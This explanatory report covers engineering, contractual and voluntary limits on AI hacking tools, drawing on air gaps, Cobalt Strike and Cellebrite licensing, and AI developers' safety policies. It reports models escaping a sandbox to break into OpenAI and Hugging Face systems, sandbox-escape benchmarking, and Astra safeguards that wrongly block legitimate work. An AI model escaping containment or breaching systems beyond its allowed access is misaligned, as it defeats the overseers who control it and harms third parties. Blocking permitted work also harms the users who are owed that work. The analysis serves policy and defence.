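# Engineering controls on powerful AI security tools in air-gapped networks and critical infrastructure

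## What is being restricted and what isolation means

An AI security tool is an AI model, or a product built on one, that can find, exploit or repair weaknesses in computer systems. Banks, hospitals, power companies and government departments want such tools because their systems contain flaws that their staff haven't found. Developers and governments want to limit who uses the tools, and where, because an intruder could use them to attack the same systems. The limit can be a contract term, a public promise or an engineering control. How well any of these works depends heavily on where the tool runs, particularly on whether the machine running it is connected to outside networks.

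The thing being restricted is a set of files. A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a usable copy of them can run the model. In a hosted deployment, the vendor or a cloud provider working with it keeps the weights and runs the model, and the customer sends requests over a network. In an on-premises deployment, the weights are stored and the model runs on machines at the customer's own site.

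### One ability, two uses

In security work, such a model generally reads source code or probes a running system, identifies a possible flaw, and writes an exploit (an input or small program that uses the flaw) to test whether the flaw is real. Defenders need this last step as much as attackers do, because automated scanners produce long lists of suspected flaws and a working exploit shows which of them matter. The work differs only after this step, when a defender repairs the flaw or an attacker uses it to get in.

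In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a case study in which its engineers used frontier models, the most capable at the time, to search the institute's own research platform for misconfigurations. An intruder could have used the same list of misconfigurations to plan a break-in. Two months earlier, AISI had said that "Frontier AI can strengthen attackers as well as defenders", as quoted in ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*.

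OpenAI, the developer of the GPT models, uses this ability to define its highest level of cybersecurity risk. Its Preparedness Framework, which grades the risks of its models, calls that level "Critical". A model reaches it if, without human help, it can find zero-day flaws (flaws for which no fix exists yet) of every severity in many well-protected real systems and build working exploits for them. A model also reaches it if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a stated goal. A bank that wanted the most thorough inspection of its own systems would want the same abilities.

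So it is difficult to remove the dangerous uses of the ability without losing the useful ones. Developers can train a model to refuse certain requests, and they can add a classifier, a separate program that scores requests or answers and can flag or block them. Both help when the wording of a request reveals its purpose, as with an order to take over a named company's server or a request to write a patch. They are less reliable when it doesn't, because a request to check whether a server has a certain flaw reads the same whether it comes from the server's owner or a thief. Most limits therefore depend on something outside the model, such as who the user is, where the model runs, which systems it can reach or the date.

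### How capable the tools are

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that two OpenAI models solved Zero Energy, the hardest of the institute's cyber ranges, in every completed run. A cyber range is a simulated network on which people or models practise attacks. In April 2026, the milestone was that a model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, could complete an attack on a small, weakly defended company network at all. By May, according to AISI, a newer version of Mythos Preview did this in 6 of 10 attempts and solved a second range in 3 of 10. Zero Energy has stronger protections than the April network, and its builders did not deliberately include a way in.

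Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, with one further run lost to an unrelated infrastructure fault. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), the models started from one machine with network access but no login credentials for the company's domains. Their only goal was to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part of the network. The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Almost anyone could afford to run the model at those prices, so only restrictions on access can keep attackers from using it.

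The test conditions limit what the result shows. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, so the figures measure what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer could get from them. The network had automated protection on its machines but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an alarm, and the models began from a better position than AISI had planned. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), cautioned against taking the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or that a model could evade a capable security team. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British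 company networks unaided.

Any restriction on a particular model is also useful only for a limited time. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and in the summer of 2026 AISI found that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Haigh expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027. If he is right, limiting access to Astra gives defenders months, perhaps a year, to use it on their own systems before comparable models are available to everyone.

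### Three places a tool can run

A regulated company with ordinary internet access, such as a bank or an insurer, is the easiest place to supply and the least isolated. Data enters and leaves through e-mail, web browsing, software updates and links to suppliers, and firewalls (filters on network traffic) and monitoring software inspect it on the way. According to Help Net Security, AISI noted that most organisations now rely on cloud services even to verify who their users are, so a network wholly on the company's premises is unusual. Hosted deployment, in which the company sends requests to the vendor and receives answers, needs no special arrangements here, and the vendor can see both the requests and the answers. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC's advice included making such networks more isolated by cutting internet access for systems that do not need it and taking offline the old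 ones that nobody can patch or monitor.

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and controllers that run physical processes such as pumps, turbines and breakers. Plants that follow the IEC 62443 series of industrial security standards divide their OT network into zones, which are groups of equipment with similar security needs, and let traffic pass between zones only along defined paths called conduits. In Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment*, Scott Reynolds, a past president of the International Society of Automation, says the plant should refuse traffic by default. Equipment can communicate with another zone, the office network or the internet only where the plant has explicitly allowed it, and an AI component without that permission cannot communicate outside its zone. Measurements typically flow from the plant to the office, while updates, new configurations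 and remote maintenance sessions go the other way.

Roy Kok of Mitsubishi Electric Iconics Digital Solutions, which makes plant-control software, says in the same article that his firm's automation systems mostly have no internet connection. He expects AI to arrive on site either as a self-contained language model or as narrower machine-learning functions. Kok has products to sell, but his expectation is reasonable because a hosted model would need a permanent conduit to the outside, which plants have good reasons not to open. Even without that conduit, a zone's isolation depends on how well staff maintain the list of permitted paths, and such lists tend to grow.

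An air gap physically separates a network from all outside networks, so data crosses only by controlled transfer. The network has no cable to the outside and should have no radio link either. In FedScoop's *What outer space teaches federal agencies about secure AI infrastructure*, HP executive Jim Nottingham mentions physically removing WiFi and Bluetooth antennas from machines meant for classified settings.

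People carry most data across an air gap by hand. Typically, an employee copies a file onto a USB drive or disc, scans it at a dedicated checking station, carries it in and logs the transfer. Before a drive leaves the building, a reviewer checks its contents. The procedure depends on people following it and on the scanner recognising harmful files. Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges and came to light in 2010, spread on USB drives.

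A data diode partly isolates a network, using hardware that lets data flow in only one direction. The usual design has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and a light sensor at the other. The receiving end has no transmitter, so no software error there can send anything back. A network with a diode still has a connection, so it isn't strictly air-gapped, though people often use the term for both. A power plant normally points the diode outwards, so that readings reach the engineers' office but no commands can come in. An intelligence agency points it inwards, to take in outside material without letting secrets leave. Neither arrangement can support a hosted AI model, because the customer has to both send a question and receive an answer.

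An on-premises model enters an air-gapped network by the same route as other files. A model with 500 billion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes. That fits on a pocket-sized drive, which can be used to carry the model out of the network as well as in.

### A missing cable and a setting

People call a computer "offline" both when it has no connection and when an administrator has switched off its internet access. An air gap leaves no network path, so an intruder needs a person or a device to create one. When access is only switched off, the path still exists and software blocks traffic along it. The block works as long as the software has no exploitable flaw, the services around it are configured correctly, and nobody with administrator rights changes the rule. An AI security tool is good at finding such flaws and configuration errors, so a software boundary contains it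 less reliably than it would almost any other program.

In July 2026, OpenAI ran internal cybersecurity tests of its models in a sandbox, an environment separated from the company's other systems and from the internet. It had turned off certain safeguards so that the results would show the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the models got around the controls that were supposed to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

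The misplaced starting position in Zero Energy had a related but much less harmful cause. Mathur reports that AISI ran those tests with the internet off, but a misconfiguration gave the models more access inside the simulated network than the researchers had intended. To measure the general problem, AISI introduced SandboxEscapeBench in March 2026, a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can break out of their sandboxes.

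Physical separation has weaknesses too. Someone has to keep checking it, because one forgotten modem or one contractor's laptop with a mobile connection is enough to break it. It also does not protect systems inside the network from each other. A model on an air-gapped plant network can reach whatever else is on that network, which may include the controllers. Mike Carr of Xona Systems, which sells remote-access products, recommends in Food Engineering that plants not give AI tools direct access to production equipment and have a person approve any change the tools propose.

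### Four failures

Suppose a water company has permission to run an AI security tool against its own pumping network. A limit on this permission has to prevent four things.

An authorised user may misuse the tool. For example, an engineer with a valid login might try it on a neighbouring utility or sell a friend time on it. An identity check would not prevent this, because the engineer's identity is genuine. Recording what the engineer does can help if someone reads the record, as can using a network that has no connection to the neighbouring utility.

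An outsider may use the tool with a stolen password or by breaking into the server. Most security measures address this failure, and it is the one isolation handles best.

An insider or outsider may copy the model's weights. This does the most lasting damage because the copy can't be recalled, it runs without account checks, logs or classifiers, and a skilled holder can retrain it to drop its refusals.

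Use may also continue after permission has ended. Permission can end because the contract has run out, the vendor has withdrawn its consent or a government has changed the rules. Everyone may have acted properly at the outset, and the water company may even believe it is still entitled to the tool. Withdrawing access that someone validly held is called revocation.

In a hosted deployment, the vendor has some answer to all four. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, which are attempts to get a model past its restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also sets stricter limits for accounts it assesses as higher risk, and its monitoring considers more context for high-risk users. If the model were installed at a customer's site, it would keep its trained refusals because they are part of the weights, but it would lose the account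 ratings and monitoring, which work only where OpenAI can see the accounts and conversations.

### Engineering, contract and promise

An engineering control is a limit enforced by the design of hardware, software or a network, such as a missing antenna or a firewall rule around an operational technology (OT) zone. It applies regardless of what the user has agreed to. A contractual limit is a use restriction that the customer has agreed to and that the vendor enforces by terminating the contract or going to court. A voluntary commitment is a developer's public promise about its own conduct, which the developer can usually revise.

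An engineering control, if it works, prevents the forbidden use. A contract can be enforced only after somebody discovers a violation, so a contractual limit on a tool that nobody can observe depends mostly on the customer's honesty and fear of discovery. A voluntary commitment binds the developer but does not restrict the customer.

In practice, these kinds of restriction mix. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it was creating more isolated sandboxes and further controlling access to model weights. The statement is a voluntary commitment, while the sandboxes, once they exist, are engineering controls that OpenAI can still loosen. A useful question about any engineering control is who can loosen it. OpenAI and AISI both had good reasons to run their tests with safeguards off, and they could do so because they controlled the set-up. Similarly, a vendor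 can edit a configuration file to turn off a classifier that the water company's engineer cannot get past.

### What an air gap takes from the vendor

An air gap works very well against outsiders. An attacker on another continent cannot reach the water company's model over the internet, even with a stolen password. But the vendor also cannot use the internet to monitor the model, update it or send revocation orders.

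Without monitoring, only people at the site can detect misuse, by reading the site's own logs, and the person misusing the tool may be one of them. Without updates, a weakness in the safeguards that the vendor fixed long ago for its hosted customers remains until somebody carries in a new version. (The same delay affects ordinary patches, which the NCSC wants organisations to apply within hours.) Without a channel for revocation, the vendor can withdraw permission but cannot stop the model from running on the air-gapped server, whereas it can close a hosted account in a minute.

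A data diode gives back one half of the connection, and it matters which half.

| Link between site and vendor | Can the vendor see how the customer uses the tool? | Can the vendor update or revoke it? |
|---|---|---|
| Internet, hosted model | Yes | Yes |
| Diode pointing outwards | Yes, if the site sends its logs | No |
| Diode pointing inwards | No | It can send the order but receives no confirmation |
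| Air gap | Only from records that someone carries out | Only if someone carries the change in, or the permission expires by itself |

Most of the engineering effort goes into the last cell. An offline licence is a signed permission that lets a disconnected machine run a tool until a set date or usage limit, after which access ends unless someone renews it. Encrypting the weights can restrict use further if the key works only inside a protected area of the processor, and only after attestation, which is signed proof from the chip of what hardware and software it is running. Neither method lets the vendor monitor the customer's activity in real time.

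Many customers would not want the vendor to be able to switch the model off. Nottingham writes in FedScoop that organisations in classified settings need control over models, weights and agents as well as their data. For such a customer, an air gap that shuts out the vendor is working as intended, and a vendor that asks for an off switch is asking for some control over the customer's operations. Better hardware settles the security part of this disagreement but not the part about who has authority.

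### Five questions for any limit

A licence check, a contract clause and a locked server are hard to compare directly, so it helps to ask the same five questions about each.

1. Who can break the limit? The answer might be anyone with a stolen password, or only an employee with administrator rights, the vendor itself, or a government with a legal order. Since July 2026 the list has to include the model.
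2. Who would notice, and how soon? It makes a great difference whether the vendor, a regulator or only the water company's own night shift is in a position to see the breach.
3. Can anyone withdraw access? A vendor may have the legal right to do so and no technical means, as with a model behind an air gap, or the means and no clear right.
4. What happens when the control itself fails? Some controls fail open, and the tool then runs without a limit. Others fail closed, and the tool stops. Failing closed sounds safer until the water company loses its security tool, through an expired certificate, on the night of an attack.
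5. Who decides? Somebody sets the limit, grants exceptions and can change the rule later. An engineering control can work perfectly and still enforce a decision that the customer, the public or a court would have made differently.

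## Licence controls on Cobalt Strike and Cellebrite

Companies sold powerful security tools for use on customers' own machines long before those tools contained AI models. Two with long public records are Cobalt Strike, which simulates attacks on company networks, and Cellebrite's products, which extract data from phones. Both vendors choose their customers and use licences to limit what those customers may do. Cobalt Strike's main problem was criminals who had never been customers and used unauthorised copies. Cellebrite's problem was state agencies that had bought its products openly, some of which kept using the products after the company cut them off.

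### Cobalt Strike's licence file and watermark

Organisations pay penetration testers to attack their networks and report the weaknesses. Cobalt Strike provides functions that both testers and real intruders need after the initial break-in. It generates a small program, Beacon, which the tester places on a compromised machine. Beacon contacts a server the tester controls, collects instructions and carries them out.

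Fortra, the American company that develops Cobalt Strike, vets buyers before it issues a licence. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Number of Unauthorized Cobalt Strike Copies Plummets 80%*, the company has long tried to restrict sales to legitimate customers. This vetting happens at the time of sale, so a security consultancy could pass every check and hire a dishonest tester a year later.

A licensed copy of Cobalt Strike also needs an authorisation file before it will start. The file contains the licence's expiry date and an identification number tied to the customer's licence key. The software reads the file on the customer's machine, so a tester can use the software in a closed network without connecting to Fortra. After the expiry date, a genuine copy won't start.

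The identification number also serves as a watermark, because Cobalt Strike writes it into the Beacon programs it generates. An investigator who recovers Beacon from a victim's computer can read the number, and Fortra can look up the customer it belongs to. This is useful when a customer misuses the tool or lets a copy leak, but much less so once somebody has altered the software, because the number may then be missing, false or shared by many unrelated criminals. The watermark does not prevent the copy from running in either case.

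Altered copies of Cobalt Strike that run without a valid licence have still spread widely. Most are older versions, according to SecurityWeek's *Cobalt Strike Abuse Dropped 80% in Two Years*, and both criminals and state-sponsored groups have used them. Axios' *Microsoft and cybersecurity firm Fortra go after top hacking tool* (2023) reports that the US Department of Health and Human Services warned hospitals about the tool in November 2021. The same year, the Conti ransomware gang tried to use it against Ireland's public health service. The licence check on these copies had failed open, so their expiry dates no longer had any effect and Fortra could not switch them off.

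### The court order, the police operation and the 80% figure

Fortra could not stop the illegal copies of Cobalt Strike themselves, so it went after the servers they depended on. It worked with Microsoft and Health-ISAC, through which healthcare organisations share information about attacks. On 31 March 2023, the US District Court for the Eastern District of New York granted the three organisations an order against the criminals' infrastructure. According to Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023), this was a change of method for its Digital Crimes Unit, which had previously disrupted the control servers of a particular malware family and was now helping a vendor remove illegal copies of a legitimate product.

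CircleID's *Microsoft, Fortra, and Health-ISAC Take Legal Action* (2023) reports that the case rested on licence agreements and copyright law. Copyright mattered because the criminals had never accepted a licence agreement and so were not bound by one. The order allowed the companies to seize domain names that criminals were using to store and share the altered versions.

In InformationWeek's *Microsoft Teams Up to Take Legal Action Against Cybercriminals*, Paige Peterson Sconzo of the security company Redacted said that such orders give some relief until the criminals change their tactics and infrastructure. To deal with this, the companies kept repeating the takedowns and automated as much of the process as they could, from identifying a server to notifying its hosting provider.

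Britain's National Crime Agency led a larger police effort, Operation Morpheus, with help from agencies in six other countries. It ran for three years and ended in coordinated takedowns in July 2024. According to The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*, the operation flagged 690 internet addresses to service providers in 27 countries, and the providers had taken down 593 of them (86%) by March 2025. That rate is high for a process that relies on so many private companies in different jurisdictions.

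Fortra's latest figure, also from March 2025, shows an 80% fall in unauthorised copies over two years, measured by the number observed "in the wild" each day, according to ITPro. Fortra and its partners had also seized more than 200 malicious domains, generally under US jurisdiction according to Cybersecurity Dive, and redirected their traffic to servers they controlled. In the United States, "dwell time" had dropped to less than a week, according to Yahoo Finance's *Cobalt Strike Takedown Effort Cuts Cracked Versions by 80%* (2025). Fortra uses this term for the time between detecting an unauthorised server and getting it taken down, although it usually means the time an intruder spends inside a network.

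The vendor's 80% figure measures the fall in observed copies, not in break-ins or victims. The count falls when a provider shuts down a server, but it would also fall if criminals hid their servers better or switched to another tool, such as Sliver, a free program with similar functions. The takedowns probably still account for a good part of the decline, because the timing fits and the seized domains and addresses are on record. The result took two years of continuous work by the vendor, a court, several police forces and one of the world's largest software companies, and about a fifth of the observed copies remained at the end.

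### Cellebrite's terms and its disabling code

Cellebrite's main product line is the Universal Forensic Extraction Device (UFED), which copies the contents of a phone connected to it. It comes as dedicated hardware or as software for an ordinary PC, and some versions can get past a phone's passcode. The company says customers may use it only in legally sanctioned investigations. Its *Our Commitment to Corporate Responsibility* page says that the same restrictions apply to approved resellers and that customers who break the terms lose product support and licence renewals. Customers may not resell or transfer the equipment without Cellebrite's written permission.

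Cellebrite Premium, a more powerful product, has stricter terms. Cellebrite keeps ownership of the equipment and sells the customer a fixed number of "actions", such as finding the passcode of one phone. The customer must keep the product in a designated room. Only staff whom Cellebrite has trained and certified may enter, normally no more than three people, and they need clearance for the customer's top-secret material. If the customer breaks any of these conditions, Cellebrite may end the licence at once.

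Another condition forbids anyone to film, record or document the extraction process. This is understandable, because a recording could reveal Cellebrite's methods, which phone makers would then block. But it also removes evidence that a court or defence lawyer might want. Access to the room is tightly controlled, and almost nobody outside it could notice misuse.

Some of the licences allow the vendor to disable the software. Cellebrite may include disabling code in its software or add it through updates, according to Law Insider's *Common use of Disabling Code Clause in Contracts*. According to Law Insider's *Common use of Invocation of Disabling Code Clause in Contracts*, Cellebrite can use the code without the customer's consent if it reasonably believes the customer is breaking the law, if there is a court or regulatory order, if an invoice is more than 60 days overdue, or if the software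 is used outside the licence. A customer who expects a dispute therefore has a reason to stop installing updates or to keep the device offline.

The practical controls Cellebrite describes on its website are narrower than those in its contract. The company says that since March 2021 it has been able to stop an internet-connected UFED from working or receiving updates when its licence expires. It is also moving all licences to annual subscriptions, and devices will then stop working as soon as their licence ends. The change suggests that not all older licences worked this way.

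Cellebrite's remaining sanction against a device that is offline and has no effective expiry date is to withhold updates. Phone makers regularly fix the flaws that extraction tools rely on, and each new phone may need a new method. A UFED without updates can still open the phones it could open before, but these make up a shrinking share of those police seize.

### What happened after Cellebrite withdrew

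On 18 March 2021, Cellebrite (2021) announced it would immediately stop selling products and services in Russia and Belarus. Reports had shown that Russia's Investigative Committee, which prosecutes opposition figures among others, was using Cellebrite's tools. The company also said it had terminated the existing Russian licences.

Cellebrite's devices kept working in Russia after the announcement. On 31 May 2021, Russian security services took the activist Andrey Pivovarov off a plane in St Petersburg, and an investigator later confiscated his iPhone 12 and MacBook. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, examined the phone after his release. Its *Russia Breaks Into Human Rights Activist’s Phone With Cellebrite* reports, with high confidence, traces of Cellebrite's tools from about 17 June 2021, three months after the announcement. The phone had recorded a USB connection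 to a machine whose identifier the researchers had previously linked to Cellebrite. A Russian interior ministry document that Pivovarov received during his prosecution also names the UFED software. The ministry's experts failed to get into his encrypted MacBook.

Other evidence covers a longer period. *Russia still using Israeli tech to hack detainees' cellphones* (Yaron, 2022), published in the Israeli newspaper Haaretz that October, reports on the Investigative Committee's own documents. Access Now's *Russia used Cellebrite tool to jail activist* (2026) adds findings by the Russian news outlet Mediazona and the Russian human rights organisation First Department.

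| Period of use in Russia | Time since the announcement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 3 months | Traces on Pivovarov's phone and an interior ministry document |
| 2022 | At least 9 months | Investigative Committee documents |
| After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 | At least 11 months | Mediazona's report on the phone of Dmitry Ivanov, an anti-war activist |
| 2024 | About 3 years | First Department's investigation of cases involving its clients |

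The later rows are weaker evidence of how long a device keeps working without updates. First Department's investigation suggests that Russian officials may have obtained software updates years after the cut-off. The Insider's *Russia's state security forces face shortage of smartphone hacking equipment* reports that UFEDs still in use at Russian border checkpoints were often bought indirectly. Citizen Lab notes that resellers in Hong Kong reportedly continued to supply equipment and updates after Cellebrite had ended access. The June 2021 case is the clearest evidence, but it shows only that the tool still worked on a recent phone three months after the cut-off.

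Cellebrite's chief marketing officer responded to the Pivovarov findings by e-mail. In *Response Requested*, Gee (2026) called any use in Russia after March 2021 "entirely unauthorized" and said that the old hardware would now be incompatible with modern phones and that such tools become ineffective "within a short period of time". He may be right about a phone bought in 2026, but this doesn't address the complaint about 2021. A phone that stays switched off in police custody receives no security fixes, so an old tool may open it years later.

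A letter from Access Now (2026), which Citizen Lab's director co-signed, had asked whether Cellebrite ever used its disabling code on the Russian devices and whether the code worked. Gee's reply did not answer. The devices may have been offline or too old to contain the code, or Cellebrite may never have sent the command. Citizen Lab concludes that the design made it difficult for the company to cut off a customer, because of the offline mode and the many UFED functions that continue to work without updates.

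Withdrawal did have some effect. The Insider, citing the Russian business publication RBC, reports that phone-hacking equipment ran short after Cellebrite and two competitors, MSAB and Magnet Forensics, left the Russian market, and that this delayed investigations and left more cases unsolved. Russian agencies turned to domestic and Chinese products. The shortage supports Gee's view that these tools lose value once vendors stop supporting them, though it took years to develop and followed the withdrawal of several vendors.

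Much less is known about Belarus. Belsat (2021) cites 17 tenders in which two Belarusian state committees sought Cellebrite products between 2013 and May 2019, including licence updates and technical support. The Belarusian authorities lost access to official updates at the same time as the Russians. No public forensic case like Pivovarov's shows how long their devices kept working.

In December 2024, Amnesty International reported that Serbian authorities had used Cellebrite's tools on the phones of a journalist and activists. Cellebrite investigated the claims and announced on 25 February 2025 that it would "stop the use of our products" by the customers concerned for the time being, according to Amnesty International's *Serbia* (2025). The Record reported that Cellebrite had decided it could no longer license its product to Serbia. It is unclear from either account whether the devices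 stopped working or the customers only lost the right to use them.

Cellebrite decided in each country whether to act, usually after outsiders had published evidence. Citizen Lab found that the company had apparently not cancelled its contracts in Kenya and Jordan, where forensic tests had also confirmed that its tools were used against activists. Cellebrite has an ethics committee that reviews sales, but it hasn't explained in detail how the committee reaches decisions.

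In January 2026, Deibert (2026), the director of Citizen Lab, asked Cellebrite to leave a customer-specific watermark in the logs of every phone it copies, a control that Cobalt Strike already had. The identifier on Pivovarov's phone pointed to Cellebrite, but the researchers needed the ministry's document and the dates of his detention to tie the extraction to a particular agency. A Citizen Lab researcher later told The Record that the company should add signed watermarks and remote disabling. Watermarks would help with disabling, because a vendor has to know which customer misused a device before it can disable the right one.

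### Which of these controls would work on an AI model

A vendor could watermark a model by making a different small, harmless change to the weights in each customer's copy. If a copy leaked, the vendor could compare it with its records and identify the source. A customer who knew this might guard the files more carefully. But the leaked copy would still run just as well, and a skilled holder might remove the watermark by retraining the model.

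A stolen AI model would be harder to find than an illicit copy of Cobalt Strike. Cobalt Strike's Beacon payload has to contact a server, usually over the internet, and investigators can look for such servers. A stolen model can run on private hardware and send out nothing except the attacks themselves, which may not reveal which model produced them. Legal action is also less certain, because Fortra could rely on copyright in code that its programmers wrote, but it is less clear that copyright protects model weights produced by training.

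Withholding updates would probably also have less effect on an AI security tool than on a UFED. A UFED's methods for opening particular phones stop working when the phone makers fix the flaws they rely on. An AI security tool can look for new flaws in code it has never seen, so one fix does not make it obsolete. Its value would still decline as defenders with newer models found and fixed the flaws it could find, but nobody can infer from Cellebrite's experience how quickly that would happen.

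AISI found that open-weight models lag closed ones by 4 to 7 months, which sets a rough upper limit on how long exclusive access matters. After that, a customer who had lost access could download a comparable model, much as Russian investigators turned to other suppliers. The months before then would be the most dangerous, and three months was enough for the extraction from Pivovarov's phone.

The vendor's main advantage is that the model needs expensive hardware. UFED software can run on an office PC, but the 500-gigabyte model used as an example earlier needs at least seven AI processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each to hold its weights. A server of that kind typically costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. This would deter a casual thief, and one who rented the machines would leave a payment record with a cloud provider. It would not deter a government, or stop a bank or power company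 from using the model after its permission had ended, because that customer would already own the server. Stopping the model there would require a control that works without the customer's cooperation, such as a licence that expires on the machine.

Restrictions that only delay attackers can still be worthwhile. In Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*, Jaya Baloo, chief operating officer and chief information security officer of the security company Aisle, accepts that access controls can slow the spread of a capability and raise its cost. But she opposes relying on them, because defenders need the same tools and have less time and money than policymakers assume. She recalls that export controls on encryption in the 1990s mainly delayed defenders, and advises security chiefs to plan as though attackers already have capable models. Her objection applies less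 to the Cobalt Strike takedowns, which targeted unauthorised copies and left paying customers alone. It applies more to vetting, because a small hospital without a security team may find it harder to qualify than a large consultancy.

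## Voluntary safety commitments by AI developers

Fortra and Cellebrite set limits on their customers through licences. AI developers have also published promises about their own conduct, such as holding back a model they judge too dangerous to release. Three of these promises are relevant to models that can hack: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026. OpenAI's framework has had the clearest effect on who can use a particular model.

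### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, first published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable. The policy set out the safeguards required at each level of capability. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, says in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

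Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in effect from 24 February 2026, replaced this with a promise to delay in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument of its own. It must then match their protections before going ahead. The promise does not apply if competitors are close and one of them cannot make such an argument.

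Anthropic justifies the change by citing a collective action problem. If one developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections determine the pace of development, and the cautious one can no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened. The argument is reasonable, but it releases the company from its pledge when the pledge would be hardest to keep.

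The new policy also has little to do with hacking. Two of its four capability thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems in a position to commit sabotage, and one concerns automated research. For now, Anthropic judges whether a model is "highly capable" by how much it could speed up AI research, so a model that is exceptionally good at hacking might not qualify. The policy covers only the catastrophic risks Anthropic considers most important, and the company addresses other harms in documents such as its Usage Policy.

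The firmest requirements in Version 3.0 concern disclosure. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months on its models' dangers, its protections and why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. It must also maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals that it calls "not hard commitments" and grades itself on. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026, almost three months early, the company met an internal testing goal by building an automated system that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting weaknesses. The comparison used classifiers for biological weapons, so it does not show how well Anthropic's cyber safeguards hold up.

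Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective 8 July, still has no cyber threshold, but it states that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the two delay promises don't cover.

In November 2026, Anthropic delayed its latest frontier model by six weeks to address security. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), included the delay among the steps Anthropic was already taking voluntarily and set out principles for AI legislation. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei may extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress by January.

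Accounts differ on what Anthropic delayed by six weeks. Johnson describes a delay to a model's release, while Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* describes a delay to training. Business Today adds that Anthropic separately postponed the general release of some frontier models until it could better detect and prevent misuse. Eadicicco's (2026) *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* also reports a pause in general releases. Amodei called the delay proactive and said no security incident had caused it. Since the July policy has no threshold for hacking, the delay looks like a separate decision by management, which could also reverse it.

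### OpenAI's Critical designation for Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework treats cybersecurity as a separate risk. OpenAI first published the framework in December 2023, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and uses it to evaluate models before deployment and determine which safeguards they need. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* defines a "High" model, one level below "Critical", as one that can develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems remotely, or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. A Critical model can do such work across many systems without human help.

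OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal evaluations and on expert assessments. After further tests, it designated the model Critical on 1 September. Astra was the first model to receive the designation, which requires stronger safeguards during development and before release.

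OpenAI then divided access to Astra between a small group of approved users, who would get its full cyber abilities, and everyone else, who would get a version with more safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned these safeguards might mistakenly flag legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. In ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may have to review the flagged action. If a customer's own software is using the model through OpenAI's programming interface, the task stops, so a power company running an overnight check this way might find it unfinished in the morning.

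The framework probably contributed to this limit, though that is hard to prove. OpenAI had defined the Critical level before it had a model that reached it, and the company presumably loses revenue by selling the full version to fewer customers. But OpenAI was also dealing with the Hugging Face incident and might have restricted Astra anyway.

### The White House Accord

President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes it as a single page. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the four steps that each company agreed to take:

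1. Monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, and make sure the models do not hack into systems "in unintended ways".
2. Give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work and that problems get fixed.
3. Have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess the same controls.
4. Appoint an independent committee of the board to oversee the work and receive reports from both the internal team and the outside auditor.

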